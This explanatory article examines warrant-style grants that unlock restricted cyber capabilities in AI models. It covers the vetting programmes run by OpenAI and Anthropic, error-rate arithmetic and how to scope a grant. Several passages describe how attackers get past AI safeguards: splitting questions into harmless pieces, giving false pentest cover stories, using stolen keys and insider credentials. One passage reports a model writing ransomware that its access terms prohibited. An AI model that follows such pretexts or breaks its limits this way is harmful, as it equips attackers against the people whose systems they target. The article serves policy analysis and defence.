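# Warrant-style authorization for temporarily unlocking restricted AI capabilities

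## Restricted AI capabilities and the idea of a temporary unlock

AI developers block some of what their models can do, mainly help with breaking into computers and working with dangerous pathogens. In both fields, a model that helps a professional can give the same help to someone who means harm. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all began lifting some of these blocks for customers they had checked. Such a permission is a little like a search warrant, with which a court allows a police officer to do one particular thing that the law otherwise forbids. It is still an open question whether developers or governments should make the two more alike.

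Suppose two people send a model the same message, asking for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in a widely used web server to break into it. One is a penetration tester whom a company has hired to attack its own servers and report what she could reach. The other is a criminal who intends to lock up a hospital's files and demand money. The tester has a good reason to ask, because trying to break in shows what an attacker could do with a flaw, as Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Her methods are the same ones that attackers use.

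A safeguard that evaluates only the text of a request has to treat the tester and the criminal the same way, because their requests are identical. It can refuse both, which sends the tester back to writing the exploit by hand, or allow both, which gives the criminal the exploit too. Better text analysis wouldn't help, because the difference between them is the tester's contract, which the model can't see. The model could ask about a contract, but the criminal can claim to have one as easily as the tester can.

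These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Refusing the researcher is an over-refusal, and helping the attacker is an under-refusal. Attackers can also cause under-refusals deliberately by breaking a question that a model would decline into innocuous-looking ones and combining the answers themselves. Hardening a model against trick prompts doesn't stop this, because the model would answer each of those questions anyway.

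Customers complain about over-refusal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes trouble for both network defenders and people who research attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had got in the way of good-faith work. It gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come from someone patching the code or from someone planning to exploit it.

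### How a hosted model blocks a request

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back, and the developer can intervene at several points in this exchange.

Refusal training changes the model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain kinds of request, such as help with stealing passwords, until it usually declines them. Classifiers are programs outside the model that sort text into categories. The service can run one on the incoming request, the outgoing answer or both, and block any text in a forbidden category. Account rules determine who may sign up, what the terms allow and when the developer suspends someone. The developer must monitor how people use the model to have grounds for suspending anyone.

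The effect of an unlock depends on which of these safeguards is blocking the request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards on and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the screening around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised security work, completed 95.0%. So for the most sensitive requests, nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, and removing the screening alone would have unlocked almost nothing. The test is OpenAI's own and covers the hard end of the field. For more ordinary defensive work, OpenAI says the screening does block legitimate users and removing it helps.

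A grant is a recorded permission that lets a named holder use a capability that is off limits to other users. An unlock is the technical change in the service that puts the grant into effect. The unlock can be an account setting when the restriction comes from screening around the model, but when the model itself refuses, OpenAI has had to give the holder a different model. An unlock can also take effect later than the grant. After OpenAI approves a customer, the unlock is off by default until an administrator at the customer's end turns it on.

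### Structured access

All this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer then can't block their requests with a classifier or suspend their account. The alternative is structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. The term comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which compares it to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

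Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that an AI model is both a file that people can copy and study and a tool that they can use. Debate about risky AI research had mostly concerned whether to publish the file or withhold it. Shevlane thinks this choice is too crude for dual-use technology. A hospital can release one fact from a medical record and withhold another, but know-how is harder to separate, because a user who knows enough to do the beneficial thing usually knows enough to do the harmful one. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that the chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could get no text from it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model. Nobody can take back published information, either, or stop the people who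 have it from passing it on.

Keeping the tool on a server avoids much of this. Shevlane describes use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and further controls that stop users from removing them by modifying or rebuilding the model. Developers can build use controls into the software or into the procedure around it, and the procedural controls make a grant possible. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can ask applicants what they plan to do and reject those who plan to diagnose, without having to delete medicine from the training data. OpenAI was already doing something like this with GPT-3, an early language model. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

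*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) generalizes the idea by separating the question of how capable a system should be allowed to become from the question of who should get each level of capability, and on what conditions. Open-weight release gives everyone the same access at every level, so the only safety measure left is a limit on capability. Controlled access alone is also insufficient, because a developer could carefully limit access to a system that nobody should be running.

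An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to companies that also earn money from selling the access. Shevlane takes this seriously, but replies that open release doesn't distribute power in the sense that matters, because it lets each user do as they like without giving anyone a say over what others do. Shevlane also argues that the decisions need not stay with the developer. Governments could set the standards, or a central body could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets which capabilities. This answers the objection only if someone sets up such a body, since a company can also run structured access without an independent decision-maker.

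### What a warrant is, and what a warrant-style grant would be

To get a search warrant, a police officer or prosecutor applies in writing to a judge or magistrate, explaining what they want to search and why. The judge has no part in the investigation and may refuse. The person whose home would be searched usually isn't there to object. *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, guidance for American judges from the National Center for State Courts, notes that these decisions often have to be quick but still call for a rigorous look at the evidence because they affect people's liberty and safety. If the judge agrees, the warrant allows the officer to search only the named place, for the named items, within a set time. Afterwards, the officer reports to the court on what they took.

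A grant that copied this arrangement would have six features:

- An independent approver. The issuer, meaning the body that decides whether to give the grant, has no stake in the answer. That excludes the applicant's employer, and also a developer that earns money from the access.
- A stated justification. The applicant says what the capability is for, in enough detail for the issuer to test the claim.
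- A specific scope. The grant lists the tasks, targets, users and models that it covers, and everything else stays blocked.
- An end date, after which the block returns unless the holder applies again.
- A record of use that a reviewer can compare with the justification.
- A power of revocation, so that the issuer can end the grant early if the holder strays outside it or the risk changes.

The features depend on one another. If the scope is vague, a record of use is of little help, because reviewers can't tell which uses fell outside it. The comparison with search warrants also has a limit. A search warrant authorises an intrusion on a particular person, whom the judge can identify and consider. An AI grant puts at risk anyone the holder might attack, and the issuer will often not know who those people are.

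The comparison with warrants doesn't seem to have an established author in the AI literature, though several works propose parts of the scheme. In Wybitul's proposal, which comes closest, the service refuses doubtful requests by default, and users unlock whole categories of knowledge by proving something about themselves, perhaps with an identity check for moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. Wybitul argues that legitimate users would be no worse off, so long as the provider asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, because they can ignore the offer. It is less certain that the public would stay as safe, since that depends on checks strict enough to keep out nearly all attackers. This permission is closer to a driving licence than to a warrant, because it certifies the person without specifying a particular use.

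*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes giving verified researchers, such as virologists, access to dual-use capabilities and revoking it from anyone who tries to bypass the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds a policy on which uses qualify and ongoing checks that a user's queries match their stated purpose. These checks would limit users to that purpose, much as a warrant limits an officer's search to the place it names.

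A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, applies the idea of outside approval to a different problem. It suggests that Congress should forbid certain high-risk government uses of AI by default and lift the ban only after the president submits a detailed proposal and Congress approves it. This closely resembles a warrant, but the executive branch would hold it, and it would cover what a government does with AI, whether or not a developer had blocked anything. Programmers already use the word "warrant" too. Tenuo, a software library listed on Lib.rs (2026), issues "warrants" to AI agents as signed digital tokens, whose scope can only shrink when one agent passes them to another. These tokens limit an agent's authority and do not unlock a model.

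### The cyber programmes of 2026

OpenAI started its vetted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. The pilot aimed to reduce friction for defenders who had verified their identity. Security teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join a separate invitation-only scheme. On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to users at the highest of several new verification levels (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It announced a limited preview of the next version on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The full version followed in June.

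On 10 August, OpenAI set up its current two levels of access under its security brand, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. A few days earlier, according to Axios, the company had said it was delaying its Astra model because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to a small group of Red customers whom it approves separately. Shao reports that researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for less than a fifth as many. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so compliance with a permission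 now depends partly on the model's training.

Anthropic took the opposite approach and declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public at all. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, the company gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

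The Cyber Verification Program first appeared in a footnote to that announcement. Anthropic was about to add new safeguards to a Claude Opus model, and security professionals whose legitimate work suffered could apply for relief. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, and AppSec Santa (2026) lists sources in which companies announced their admission by mid-May. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the programme's early form, which was free and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion in August. On 6 October the company replaced the single level of access with three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models, and Glasswing's existing members move into Specialized Access. Google's Fairwind Program offers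 vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber guardrails.

The full warrant-style scheme remains a proposal. Customers today mostly hold a standing permission from the vendor. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval e-mail sent on 2 September and posted online by a customer, ties the permission to a single account and limits it to the uses that the customer had described. It also gives notice of continuing monitoring and reserves a right to revoke or narrow the permission. These terms cover four of the six features, at least in outline. The permission lacks an independent approver, since Anthropic made the decision itself, and the e-mail gives no end date.

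The October rules change this only for the top tier, Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company reviews every application for this tier in collaboration with the US government. This is the closest either company's programme comes to having an outside approver. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent third-party body might host large security projects like Glasswing, but it didn't propose that such a body should decide who gets access. Records are also uneven because some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Both companies make some provision for this arrangement.

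| Feature | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approver | No; OpenAI decides | No; Anthropic decides, with US government involvement in the top tier |
| Stated justification | Yes; OpenAI weighs the intended use | Yes; applicants describe their security work |
| Specific scope | Partly; a named workspace or project and an approved use | Partly; a tier, a named organisation and a described use |
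| End date | None in the programme guide | None in the programme guide |
| Record of use | Monitoring; zero data retention needs a separate arrangement | Data retention by default, with exemptions |
| Revocation | OpenAI controls access, but the programme guide gives no procedure | Yes; Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations |

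## Checking who is applying

Before giving a grant, an issuer has to check whether the applicant is who they say they are, whether their organisation is real and competent, and whether the work they describe is legitimate. The evidence gets weaker in that order. A passport can establish a person's name and a public register can confirm that a company exists, but no document can show what the applicant will later do with an exploit.

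### The person

Most of OpenAI's rules for individuals concern the applicant's account. Applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They must instead register at least two stronger sign-in methods, including a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present at sign-in. Only then can they start the identity check. OpenAI may still refuse someone who completes every step, and those it approves get only Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI notes that some may have it as an exception.

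The physical key matters because an identity check only establishes who was present when the check took place. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it checks the model of the key at registration. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. So a thief who learns everything about the account still needs the key, and a holder who wants to lend the account has to hand the key over. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that the requirement would begin on 1 September, and it later gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

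Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may also ask for a live selfie to match the person to the ID. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest of its three tiers. Both companies therefore treat proof of identity as enough for defensive work at most, and expect anyone who asks for more access to be backed by an organisation.

### The organisation

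OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how companies apply. The applicant fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-verification firm, e-mails the company's contact for a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then reviews eligibility and suitability itself, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Daybreak Red needs a separate approval, and the company must make its staff use single sign-on, which puts their logins under its central control. OpenAI also approves GPT-6 Cyber separately, and the programming interface for that model by default accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

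"Know Your Business" comes from banking. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the rules that American banks follow. A bank has to confirm who a customer is, learn what activity is normal for that customer and examine high-risk customers more closely. Banks have a strong reason to do this properly because the law makes them liable for what criminal customers do with the money. Helton notes that nobody yet knows whether courts will treat AI companies the same way.

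OpenAI describes its criteria only in general terms, while Anthropic is much more specific about Red Team Access, its tier for offensive testing. Every organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the other information required depends on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems) | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand; and certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |
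| Established security or testing firm | One of: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the incident-response association FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two or more certified testers; and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
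| Government red team | The team's name, leader and size; the same confirmation about approval of tests; and certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |

CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, and a CVE credit names whoever found one. One recent credit can be all the evidence of competence the list requires from a firm, though Anthropic warns that meeting the list's requirements doesn't guarantee approval. A credit used to imply considerable skill, but it probably implies less now that models help researchers find hundreds of flaws.

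Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. It usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot, since an applicant can make either in a few minutes. But for the organisation's own security, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word. A Red Team applicant attests that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in methods, keeps work on company accounts and devices, controls outgoing network traffic and carries out background checks. The organisation vets the people who will use the model, and its administrators can later add others from the team named in the application, up to 75 people in all, without applying again.

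### The purpose

The evidence of an applicant's purpose is mostly the applicant's own statements. Both companies ask what the security work is, and OpenAI also has legal attestations and a policy against using its models on systems without permission. A false attestation gives OpenAI grounds to act against a firm with a reputation and assets to lose, but it does little to deter a criminal who signed with someone else's name.

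The smaller firm's statement of work is better evidence because it involves a client, but it shows only that a client hired the firm for a past job, not that the next target will have agreed. The penetration tester who wants an exploit for a web server could prove to an issuer that she does this for a living, but she would need a new contract for each job to prove that she is allowed to test that particular server. Anthropic instead asks in-house and government teams to confirm that the right person authorises each test in advance, which leaves the checking to them.

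For Specialized Access, the top tier, applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list what they can't accomplish with Red Team Access. The list is a test of need, so an honest and skilled applicant could fail it.

An unsupported statement of purpose is very weak evidence, since attackers have already lied to AI models about what they were doing. The Hacker News (2026) reported on two hacking campaigns in which, according to the security company Trend Micro, the attackers got around AI safeguards by presenting their requests as authorised penetration testing. One of the groups broke into six Mexican government bodies in just over a week. Anthropic described an earlier extortion case in which the attacker put a cover story in a file that supplied context for every session. The attacker claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts, which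 an issuer could at least have asked to see.

### Reasons for refusal

In early October 2026, Anthropic published a list of reasons why an organisation might not get access. Some concern the applicant itself, whose main business may not be defence, whose identity Anthropic may be unable to confirm, or which may not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for. The others concern third parties who might reach the capability through an honest applicant. Anthropic considers the risk of diversion, in which someone other than the approved holder ends up with the capability, and the risk that access could be "compelled", for example by a government that orders a local company to hand it over. A company can't do much about either risk, especially the second, which depends on the laws of the country where it operates.

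Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capability on or repurpose it. Search warrants are issued to police, but here working for the police counts against an applicant. These organisations aren't banned, since the evidence list has a row for government red teams.

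A later version of the guide omits these reasons. Anthropic may well still apply them, but a security firm with army clients will now find detailed instructions on what to submit and no warning about its clients.

### What the error rates mean

Any check makes two kinds of mistake, approving malicious applicants and refusing honest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented, as neither company's programme guide gives real ones.)

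The check refuses about 500 of the 9,990 honest applicants and approves an average of 0.5 of the 10 malicious ones. About 98% of the people refused are honest, so a refusal is very poor evidence of bad intent. Honest applicants who are refused aren't much worse off than before they applied, but they go back to the public models, whose safeguards block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

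On average, the check lets in half an attacker out of ten. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table shows results for other catch rates, with wrongful refusals held at 5%.

| Malicious applicants caught | Average number approved, out of 10 | Chance that at least one gets in | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
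| 50% | 5 | 99.9% | about 500 |
| 80% | 2 | 89% | about 500 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% | about 500 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | about 500 |

The catch rate makes almost no difference to how many people the check refuses, since nearly all the people it refuses are honest. Cutting the rate of wrongful refusals from 5% to 1% would spare about 400 of them. But it is hard to change one rate without changing the other. If Anthropic required every testing firm to be accredited, it would probably stop more criminals, but it would also shut out small firms that can't afford accreditation.

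Whether a 40% chance is tolerable depends on what one attacker could do with the access. It might be fine for a tier that helps people analyse malware, but it looks much worse for a model that writes working exploits. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence at the higher tiers.

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If the second check were independent of the first, it would cut the number of honest people left out from 500 to 25, while the average number of malicious applicants approved would roughly double, to about one. But second attempts aren't independent, because a freelancer with no certificates will fail again for the same reason, and Anthropic can compare a suspicious application with the previous one.

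### OpenAI's verification error

In August 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and said the fault was its own error. It told these users to reapply under the current requirements but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes losing access without warning after more than a month. Support staff confirmed the fault and told the user to reapply. The new check failed, with a message that the user's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. Support said it could neither change that result nor restore the earlier approval. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing access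 one day after the welcome e-mail.

OpenAI hasn't explained what went wrong. Correcting the fault meant removing people, so the original check may have wrongly approved some of them, but that is a guess. The forum posts can't settle the question, because an honest tester and an impostor would write the same complaint.

The posts do show that a refused applicant can find out very little. OpenAI's support staff can't give details of the checks behind a verification result, and they can't override it. There is a decent argument for this secrecy, since a criminal who learns which check failed knows what to fix. But an honest applicant also needs to know what to fix. Anthropic's published evidence list is a reasonable compromise, because everyone can see what evidence would count without learning why a particular person failed.

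### How attackers get past a sound check

The 95% catch rate assumed that malicious applicants apply under their own identities. If they used honest people's identities instead, the check would refuse them only as often as it refuses honest people. At a 5% refusal rate, nine or ten of the ten attackers would get in. Someone who steals an already approved account doesn't face the check at all.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals using several of these methods, though mostly against ordinary accounts. Attackers steal API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to identify a customer's account. A stolen key gives them free computing and also hides them, because their activity appears under the customer's name. One criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone political hacker worked for a month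 entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic now requires keys for Defense Access to expire after seven days. The same rule would have made both campaigns harder, at least if the thieves couldn't steal the replacement keys.

Identity checks are vulnerable too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, including identity verification, and stored the verified accounts for later. The same criminal sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. The victim completed a genuine check, and the criminal took over the verified session. Photo ID and a selfie don't prevent this, because both are real. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic says other groups have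 tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, AI vendors and evaluators.

An insider can pass an identity check without faking anything. A small group from a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day in April that Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no indication that its own systems were affected. Anthropic's choice of partner organisations for Mythos made no difference here, because the group came in through a supplier.

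Even a truthful application from a skilled professional doesn't show what that person intends. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed that two of the companies they were extorting had paid them bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000. In a separate espionage operation, one operator had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. An issuer would take such payouts and work experience as signs of a legitimate career. Tests of competence are especially weak evidence of intent, since a good attacker has the same skills as a good tester.

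### Misuse by approved users

There seems to be no public case of an approved user of either company's programme using the access to attack someone. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its account of cyber operations doesn't identify any offender as a member of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models.

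This is encouraging, but not strong evidence. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and they involved Opus models, which the programme covered at the time. Misuse by an approved tester would also be harder to spot than misuse by an ordinary customer, because the tester has permission to write exploits.

The closest thing to a documented failure is an experiment by Helton, who does offensive security work and applied to Anthropic's programme in April 2026. Within days, Anthropic approved the application for dual-use work but still prohibited ransomware. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware for Helton anyway. Nobody was harmed, and Helton applied before the detailed evidence list of October. But Helton found that the verification "wasn't exactly robust", and a malicious applicant who passed it that spring could apparently have obtained ransomware too.

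## Defining what a grant permits

An issuer that has decided to trust an applicant must still write down what the applicant may do. Search-warrant law has a strict rule for this, called the particularity rule. In the United States, it comes from the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to be supported by good evidence and to have a text "particularly describing the place to be searched" and the people or things to be seized. A warrant to look for stolen goods anywhere in Boston would be invalid, however strong the evidence that Boston contained some.

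The rule was a response to general warrants, which left officers to decide whom to search. In 1763 a British secretary of state sent messengers to find whoever wrote, printed and published an issue of *The North Briton* that attacked a speech by the king. The warrant named none of them. The messengers arrested nearly fifty people, including the politician John Wilkes, who sued and won. In the American colonies, customs officers held writs of assistance, which let them search any house for smuggled goods and stayed in force until six months after the king's death. In both cases the searchers chose the targets, so no judge could weigh the evidence against a particular person or house beforehand.

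American courts still apply the rule strictly. In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), a federal agent listed the weapons he expected to find on a Montana ranch in his application, but described the house in the warrant's space for things to seize. The Supreme Court held the search unconstitutional, although a magistrate had seen the list, because the warrant neither contained the list nor referred to it. An AI grant could have the same defect if the details stay in the application. Anthropic's approval e-mail limits customers to the uses they described when they applied, and the company lets them download a copy of the application, so a tester can at least check which uses she described.

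### The fields of a scope

A search warrant mostly has to specify a place and a list of things, while an AI grant has to specify the types of task, the targets, the models, the users, the purpose, whether the work is for the holder or a client, and which acts stay forbidden throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic set the permitted tasks, models and users by tier.

| Tier | Tasks | Models | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
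| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Sorting and checking reported flaws, code review, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, responding to incidents, testing patches | Fewer refusals on general-purpose models up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Individuals, or staff whom an administrator enables; no seat limit in the guide |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on newer general-purpose models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval | Staff whom an administrator enables; no seat limit in the guide |
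| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Much the same defensive work as Daybreak Blue | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools, developing exploits | The same | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | The same | Up to 25 |

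The tasks are harder to separate than the table suggests. Under Anthropic's rules, Defense Access covers validating a vulnerability, or confirming that a reported flaw is real, while developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. But the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it. A defender and the company could disagree in good faith about which access a request requires, and Anthropic warns that even permitted work may meet some refusals while it adjusts the safeguards.

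OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they apply existing permissions to new models. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue changes nothing on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where the customer needs Red. OpenAI therefore decides with each model how far existing permissions reach. Anthropic's tiers cover its models "starting with" certain versions, which suggests that an approved customer will get later models under the same permission. OpenAI's approach is closer to a warrant. When permissions carry over automatically, a much stronger model can turn a modest permission into a large one without anyone reviewing it again.

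Anthropic enforces its seat limits. Every administrator of an organisation takes up a seat, and if the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. Still, 75 is a lot of people to allow to write exploits, and Anthropic asks in-house teams for a headcount, not a list of members.

Neither company's programme guide requires applicants to list their targets. OpenAI allows work on systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and Anthropic's tiers cover "authorized" testing. A search warrant, by contrast, names the place to be searched. The permitted purpose is whatever security work the applicant described, which may be one job or everything a department does.

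Anthropic has more precise rules for client work. An approval covers the holder's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. A testing firm with Red Team Access can't use it on a client's systems until Anthropic has separately approved that service. This is usually a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. A company may also build a defensive product on Defense Access, as long as its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet take applications for products that customers can prompt freely. Without such rules, one approved firm could sell unvetted people access to an unlocked model. OpenAI also forbids resale and third-party access, and refers companies planning customer-facing uses to a separate partner programme.

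All three of Anthropic's tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban affects only people who state their intent. Several of the others are easier to apply because Anthropic can often recognise the act from the request, whoever owns the target. The bans also rule out some legitimate work. For example, a bank might want to overload its own website to test whether it would survive an attack, but Anthropic's list makes no exception for owners.

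OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy depends more on permission. It forbids dual-use activity that is malicious, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds the authorisation given. The policy would allow the bank's test, but OpenAI can apply the rule only if it knows what the system's owner has allowed.

### A sample grant for a water utility

Suppose a water utility hires a small firm to find out whether an outsider could reach its pumps through the internet. A grant that filled in every field might look like this. (The names and addresses are fictional.)

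| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Alder Security, a testing firm |
| Users | R. Osei, M. Lindqvist and T. Banerjee, and nobody else |
| Client and purpose | Northmere Water; to learn whether an attacker on the internet could gain control of its pumps |
| Targets | The customer website at portal.northmere.example; the staff remote-access gateway at 203.0.113.20; two spare pump controllers on a test bench with no connection to the plant |
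| Permitted tasks | Looking for flaws in the listed targets, writing exploits for them, and running each exploit against a listed target to validate it |
| Forbidden acts | Anything that could disrupt the live controls, including commands to pumps, valves or chemical dosing; overloading any system; copying customers' data; touching any system not listed |
| Model | One named version |
| Period | Fourteen days from 8 a.m. on 11 January 2027 |
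| Changes | The testers stop at the edge of the list and apply for an amendment |

The test bench lets the testers validate an exploit for a pump controller without risking anyone's water supply. It also makes the test less realistic, because the spare controllers may not have the same settings as the ones in the plant. The utility has to decide whether that matters, but an issuer shouldn't let it put its customers at risk for a more realistic test.

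The amendment rule will annoy the testers most. Much of a penetration test's value comes from following a path from one system to the next, as an attacker would. If the gateway leads to a server that belongs to one of the utility's suppliers, the grant doesn't cover it and the testers need an amendment, much as police who find evidence of a different crime may need a second warrant. Because the testers have only fourteen days, they need an answer to their request within hours.

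Under Anthropic's programme, the firm would probably need Specialized Access, which covers critical infrastructure, and a separate approval for client work. (Anthropic's examples are power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, so a test of the customer website alone might fall under Red Team Access.) With both approvals, the firm would have a standing permission it could also use for other clients, as long as the service stayed the same.

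A separate grant for each job limits access much more tightly, but it has to arrive before the job ends. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but says reviews currently take longer, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. A full review for every fourteen-day test would therefore be impractical. An issuer could instead vet the firm once, then check only the targets, the dates and the client's consent for each new job.

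### Proving authority over a target

The client's consent is the hardest of these to check, because an address or some code in a request doesn't show who owns the system. Addresses inside an office network are even less informative, because private networks reuse the same ranges, so 10.0.0.5 is a different machine in each.

Anthropic requires advance confirmation from in-house and government red teams, but doesn't list it as a requirement for testing firms, whose work is attacking other people's computers. A firm applying to serve clients must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and must name a company officer who signs off. The list doesn't include the client's permission either.

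One possible proof is control of a domain. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already check this by giving the applicant a random code and confirming that it appears on the website or in the domain's public records. An AI issuer could do the same for portal.northmere.example. Alder Security couldn't place the code itself, so somebody at the utility would have to help, which is some evidence that the utility knows about the test. A computer can do the check in seconds. But a criminal who has already broken into the website could place the code too. The check also wouldn't cover the pump controllers, which have no domain, or a server that the utility rents from a hosting company with its own rules about testing.

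A signed letter from the owner can cover all of these, and it can set out limits as well as permission. Penetration testers often carry one in case somebody calls the police. Letters are easy to forge, so the issuer would have to check with the owner through a phone number or address it had found itself. Even a genuine letter may come from someone who had no right to sign it. In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers whom the state's court administration had hired to break into a county courthouse. They had a letter from the state, but the sheriff objected that the building belonged to the county. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Ownership of a computer system is often divided too, since one company may own the data, another the software and a third the machine.

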